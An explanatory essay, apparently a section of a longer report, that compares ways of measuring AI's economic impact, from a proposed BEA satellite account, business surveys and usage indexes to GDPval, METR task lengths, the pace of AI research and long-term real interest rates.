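A satellite account brings together activity already counted in GDP that relates to one theme. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has made them for tourism, outdoor recreation and the marine economy (1.8 percent of US GDP in 2022). *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes how BEA could make one for AI. Statisticians would choose the product categories that contain AI, estimate how much of each is AI, and then use the tables that link products to industries to calculate AI's contribution to GDP, jobs and pay.

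The middle step is the hardest. Suppose a category of data services has sales of $400 billion, and company reports suggest that a quarter of them come from AI. If value added is 60 percent of sales across the category, and it employs two people per $1 million of sales, the simplest method would attribute $60 billion of GDP and 200,000 jobs to AI. But an AI data centre needs more equipment and fewer staff than most other data services, so the jobs figure would be much too high.

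The total also depends on how AI is defined. The Census Bureau defines it as computer systems and software, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology includes hardware. Highfill and colleagues add that one could argue for including data centre construction, which would greatly increase the total during a building boom.

Collecting new government data that separates AI from other products would take many years. BEA would therefore depend on outside sources, such as Nvidia's financial reports or a private firm's database of AI sales, which may be too expensive. The National Science Foundation asked companies about AI research in 2019, and 2,590 reported spending on it, but the foundation hasn't asked consistently since.

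In late November 2026, BEA still said it planned to publish in 2026 the experimental AI statistics its director had promised in June. It now calls their subject "super intelligence" because a presidential order of September 29 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch. Even if the first edition is good, BEA might not update it regularly. The latest edition of the digital-economy account on its *Digital Economy* page came out in December 2023 and covers only the years through 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

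A satellite account would measure AI production, not users' gains from it. Its headline figure would probably be AI's share of GDP, which could stay small while AI spread widely, as information technology's share did. Real growth in AI output would be more informative, but estimating it would depend on the disputed price indexes for AI.

### Tasks, time and outcomes

Coyle and Poquiz propose adding questions to labour-force surveys about which tasks people do, how long each takes and which technologies they use. One of their examples is a news organisation where AI drafts routine articles and a smaller group of editors checks them. Employment figures would show fewer journalists, but not that the remaining ones now spend their days checking facts instead of writing, which might be the more important change.

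They also propose measuring outcomes, because AI can reduce recorded output without making people worse off. If 1,000 patients a month each pay $100 to see a doctor, and a chatbot correctly tells 300 of them that they don't need to, measured output falls by $30,000. The same number of people get the right care, and 300 of them save a trip. A count of correct diagnoses or of hours spent waiting would show an improvement where GDP shows a decline. But outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a mild flu season, so statisticians would need a comparison group.

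Task data could show AI's effects early, since people change how they work before their employer's output changes. They also suit uneven progress better than GDP does, because they record tasks such as drafting and checking separately. Uneven gains become a problem only when someone combines the tasks into a single number and has to choose a weight for each.

Time-use data are hard to use as an indicator because existing surveys are infrequent, coarse and unconnected to production statistics. Technology companies have more timely data, such as location records that show whether people commute less, and Coyle and Poquiz suggest that these companies share anonymised versions with statistical agencies. However, the companies' app users aren't a random sample of the population, and a company could stop sharing at any time.

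Coyle and Poquiz also suggest watching national electricity output, which agencies already measure well. But forecasts put growth in US data centres' power demand at 7 to 18 percent a year to 2030, far below the recent growth in AI computing capacity, so electricity is a poor guide to how much work the computers do.

### What firms spend and what agencies ask

Surveys can also measure what firms spend on AI. In March 2026, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues asked American executives about their firms' AI spending, including software, subscriptions, hardware, training and technical support (*How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, 2026). Firms had spent an average of $1,358 per employee in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, which comes to about $280 billion for all private employers.

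A few firms account for much of this spending. More than half expected to spend no more than $200 per employee, less than a year's chatbot subscription at $20 a month, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. Barrero and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of answers. Without the cap, the 2026 average would be $3,108 and the national total about $420 billion.

These figures help show how much productivity growth the J-curve could be hiding. The expected increase in spending in 2026 is about $96 billion, or 0.3 percent of US GDP. Even if the national accounts missed all of it, true growth would be only about 0.3 percentage points higher than measured growth. The survey didn't ask about the hours that managers and staff spend redesigning their work, so the hidden amount could be larger. Spending can also be misleading because it can fall while AI use rises. If the price of AI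 falls by 90 percent and a firm uses five times as much, its spending halves.

No official US survey yet regularly measures AI spending. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* asked the Census Bureau to add a line for AI to its main yearly survey of businesses. It also asked the bureau to keep collecting data on software spending, which the foundation understood was about to be dropped. PolicyRisk's *Census Bureau Refreshes Business Money Quiz for 2026 Efficiency* says the revised survey will collect software spending.

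Agencies have been quicker to measure whether firms use AI at all. The Census Bureau has asked firms about this since its 2019 Annual Business Survey, according to BEA's *Research Spotlight*. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the bureau proposed moving three AI questions from an occasional supplement into its biweekly survey. The questions cover generative AI and AI's effects on the number of employees and on new employees. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks once a year, and found that 13.5 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. Britain's two surveys both put AI use at about 34 percent in transport, storage and communication and 11 or 12 percent in construction. British and EU accounts still combine software research with purchased copies of software, which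 makes investment in AI hard to isolate.

Changes in the wording of the U.S. Census Bureau's survey question have made its figures on AI use by firms harder to compare over time. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts use among firms with at least 250 employees. It was about 12 percent in September 2025, about 30 percent in February 2026 after the bureau broadened the question, and 40.7 percent by October. On October 19, 2026, the bureau changed the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", though it explains that this is its new name for AI. If some respondents take the new name to mean something more advanced, measured use could fall while actual use rises.

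Firms' plans have become a better guide to their AI use in the near future, according to a BEA comparison of expected and actual use reported by TechInformed. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did.

### The Federal Reserve's collection of public data

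Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board have combined many of the available series in one data file. They expect AI to become more capable and cheaper first, then firms to invest in it and adopt it, and only then productivity and employment to change. The file begins with the length of software tasks that AI can complete, the cost of computing, and South Korean export prices for memory chips, since two Korean companies make about 70 percent of the main type worldwide. It then covers capital spending, data-centre construction, US chip production and business adoption, and finally productivity and jobs.

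Each series has gaps. Technology companies' capital spending includes much besides AI. For example, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. These figures could also increasingly understate the total as companies rent more of their data centres. The file's jobs data cover layoffs and vacancies in the information sector, but many programmers work in professional and technical services.

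When growth is uneven, the most useful comparison is between sectors with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed sectors, but the difference has been fairly steady over time, so it probably reflects causes that predate AI. A widening gap would be better evidence of AI's effect. However, the measured gap might not widen if AI lowered prices and the price indexes missed the fall.

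In July 2026, Soto and colleagues concluded that the country was still building AI infrastructure and that AI had not yet displaced workers broadly. Their data are public and mostly official, but they expect the series that would confirm a transformation to change last.

### Usage records and tests of paid work

AI companies can see what people use their products for. Anthropic's Economic Index uses the company's model, Claude, to match anonymised conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. In the first edition, published in February 2025, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36 percent of occupations. By January 2026 the figure was 49 percent, but it counts every task that appeared in any edition, so it cannot fall. Soto and colleagues note that use was concentrated in software development, technical writing and analysis.

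The index covers one company's customers, so it could change because Claude gained popularity among programmers, even if the economy used no more AI. It also counts conversations in which Claude didn't help. In November 2025, Anthropic estimated from the tasks in Claude conversations that universal adoption of current models over ten years would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. It reduced this to roughly one point after allowing for tasks that Claude got wrong. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index of how intensively firms use generative AI. That index would draw on surveys as well as data from AI providers, so it would depend less on any one company.

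Other researchers test AI on work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy, with tasks that take an experienced professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, the best model matched or beat the person's work in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 that December and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

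The Remote Labor Index (2025), by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. The projects took people an average of 29 hours each. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of them to a standard a client would accept. Models have improved a great deal since, so that score is only a baseline.

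The two tests gave very different scores in the same autumn, partly because a long project can fail at any step. If a project has ten steps and AI does each one acceptably 70 percent of the time, it completes about 3 percent of projects (0.7^10). At 95 percent per step it completes 60 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 90 percent. Scores on tests of whole projects can therefore stay near zero through years of progress and then rise very quickly, much as total output does in the weak-links models.

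The Remote Labor Index also includes autoflation, the percentage fall in the cost of completing all its projects when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each, human or AI. If 100 projects cost $600 each and AI can do three of them for $10 each, the total cost falls by about 3 percent. Autoflation is closer to an economic statistic than a pass rate is, because it gives expensive projects more weight.

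Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index shows whether anyone is using AI for the kind of work it tests. GDPval states each task clearly at the start, whereas much of a professional's job is finding out what the client needs. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work done in teams and most work that isn't freelance.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it in half of its attempts. According to Soto and colleagues, this length rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every six months. Measured from GPT-4o in May 2024, it doubled every three months, so the trend depends heavily on the period chosen.

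By 2026 METR was running out of tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was that the model had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 14.5 hours, with a margin of error from 6 to 98 hours. The measure gives a very early signal, but it covers the kind of work where AI improves fastest. A model that succeeds half the time may also be of little use to a firm that can't easily check the result.

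### How fast AI research itself is moving

If AI speeds up AI research, better models will arrive sooner, and the effects may reach the rest of the economy later. GDP would barely reflect this at first, because statisticians generally value a company's own research at what it costs. If AI helped the same researchers discover twice as much for the same money, recorded investment would not change.

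METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February.

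The share formula gives a rough check on whether these figures are consistent. If AI made 26 percent of research infinitely productive, the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 and researchers moved freely to the remaining work, output would rise about 1.8-fold. Claude is not infinitely productive, so the work it leads can't easily explain a doubling of the pace of improvement. That pace differs from research output, and Claude's share had probably grown by October, but if METR is right about the cause, AI is probably also speeding up much of the work that people still lead.

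Both estimates have weaknesses. Well-specified tasks are the easiest to train and test on, so models may be improving more slowly at vaguer work. Anthropic's 26 percent relies on ratings by its own models and counts leading an unimportant project as leadership. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

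A company might exaggerate such figures to impress investors or play them down to avoid regulation. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders can check the pace by testing released models, but only after a delay, and a company may never release its best ones.

If AI led most of a company's research and its models improved no faster than before, something else would be holding research back, perhaps the computing power needed for experiments. That would count against forecasts that automating research would quickly lead to explosive growth.

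### Real interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using bond markets to gauge whether investors expect transformative AI, in a 2023 essay and later in a paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes up the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Long-term real rates should therefore rise before transformative AI arrives, whether investors expect it to go well or badly.

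In the standard model,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption per person,

where θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1 percent and θ equal to one, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that across countries and years, higher long-term real rates did tend to go with faster expected and actual growth. The evidence on fear of extinction is thinner. Because real rates were low when they wrote the essay, they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years. Anyone sure that the investors were wrong could have made money by betting on higher rates.

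Bond yields are a much weaker signal if investors think transformative AI is possible but not certain. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance that a bond's repayment will be nearly worthless to them, because they will be extremely rich or dead, should pay at most about 10 percent less for the bond. For a bond that makes its only payment after T years, a probability p of such an outcome raises the yearly return by at most −ln(1 − p)/T.

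| Probability of transformation well before repayment | Rise in 30-year real rate | Rise in 10-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 6.9 points |

A rise of 0.35 points would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in bond markets. Low long-term rates are good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth likely soon, but they can't show that investors have ruled it out.

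Even if everyone expected fast growth, interest rates might rise less than the model predicts. Trammell's argument about new goods implies that if AI leads to products people want badly, an extra dollar could stay valuable to them even when they are far richer, so they would still want to save. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might also save more, which would push rates down. However, government deficits and borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if nobody expects AI to transform the economy.

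Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term US interest rates, including those on inflation-protected bonds, typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes less likely. That would be a strange response to better AI, unless the new models fell short of investors' expectations. The study covers few releases, and other news in the same weeks may also have moved rates.

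### Comparing the indicators

Most of the earliest measures depend on AI companies, and most official measures come late. Bond prices are public and immediate, but too many other things affect them.

| Indicator | What it measures | How early it would move | Effect of uneven gains | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI satellite account | Production of AI | Late, with a lag of a year or more | AI's share can stay small as its price falls | Statistical agencies, relying partly on company data |
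| Task, time-use and outcome statistics | How people work and what results | Early, if agencies collect them often | Shows each task separately, but a total needs weights | Agencies and technology companies |
| Surveys of AI spending | What firms pay for AI | Before output changes | Falling prices can hide rising use | Central banks and statistical agencies |
| Federal Reserve collection | Capability, investment, adoption, productivity and jobs | In stages, with productivity and jobs last | Compares sectors by exposure to AI | Mostly public agencies |
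| Anthropic Economic Index | What people use Claude for | Early | Mostly records work where AI is already useful | Anthropic |
| GDPval | Quality of AI's work on set tasks | Before adoption | Can look high while whole jobs remain out of reach | OpenAI |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of whole projects AI can complete | Before adoption, but after GDPval | Stays low until the weakest steps improve | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
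| METR task length | Length of software tasks AI can complete | Very early | Covers only a fast-improving field | METR |
| Speed of AI research | Pace of progress inside AI companies | Potentially earliest | Covers a sector too small to move GDP | AI companies, with some access for METR |
| Long-term real interest rates | Investors' expectations of growth and disaster | Before growth, if investors foresee it | New goods can weaken the link with growth | Public markets |
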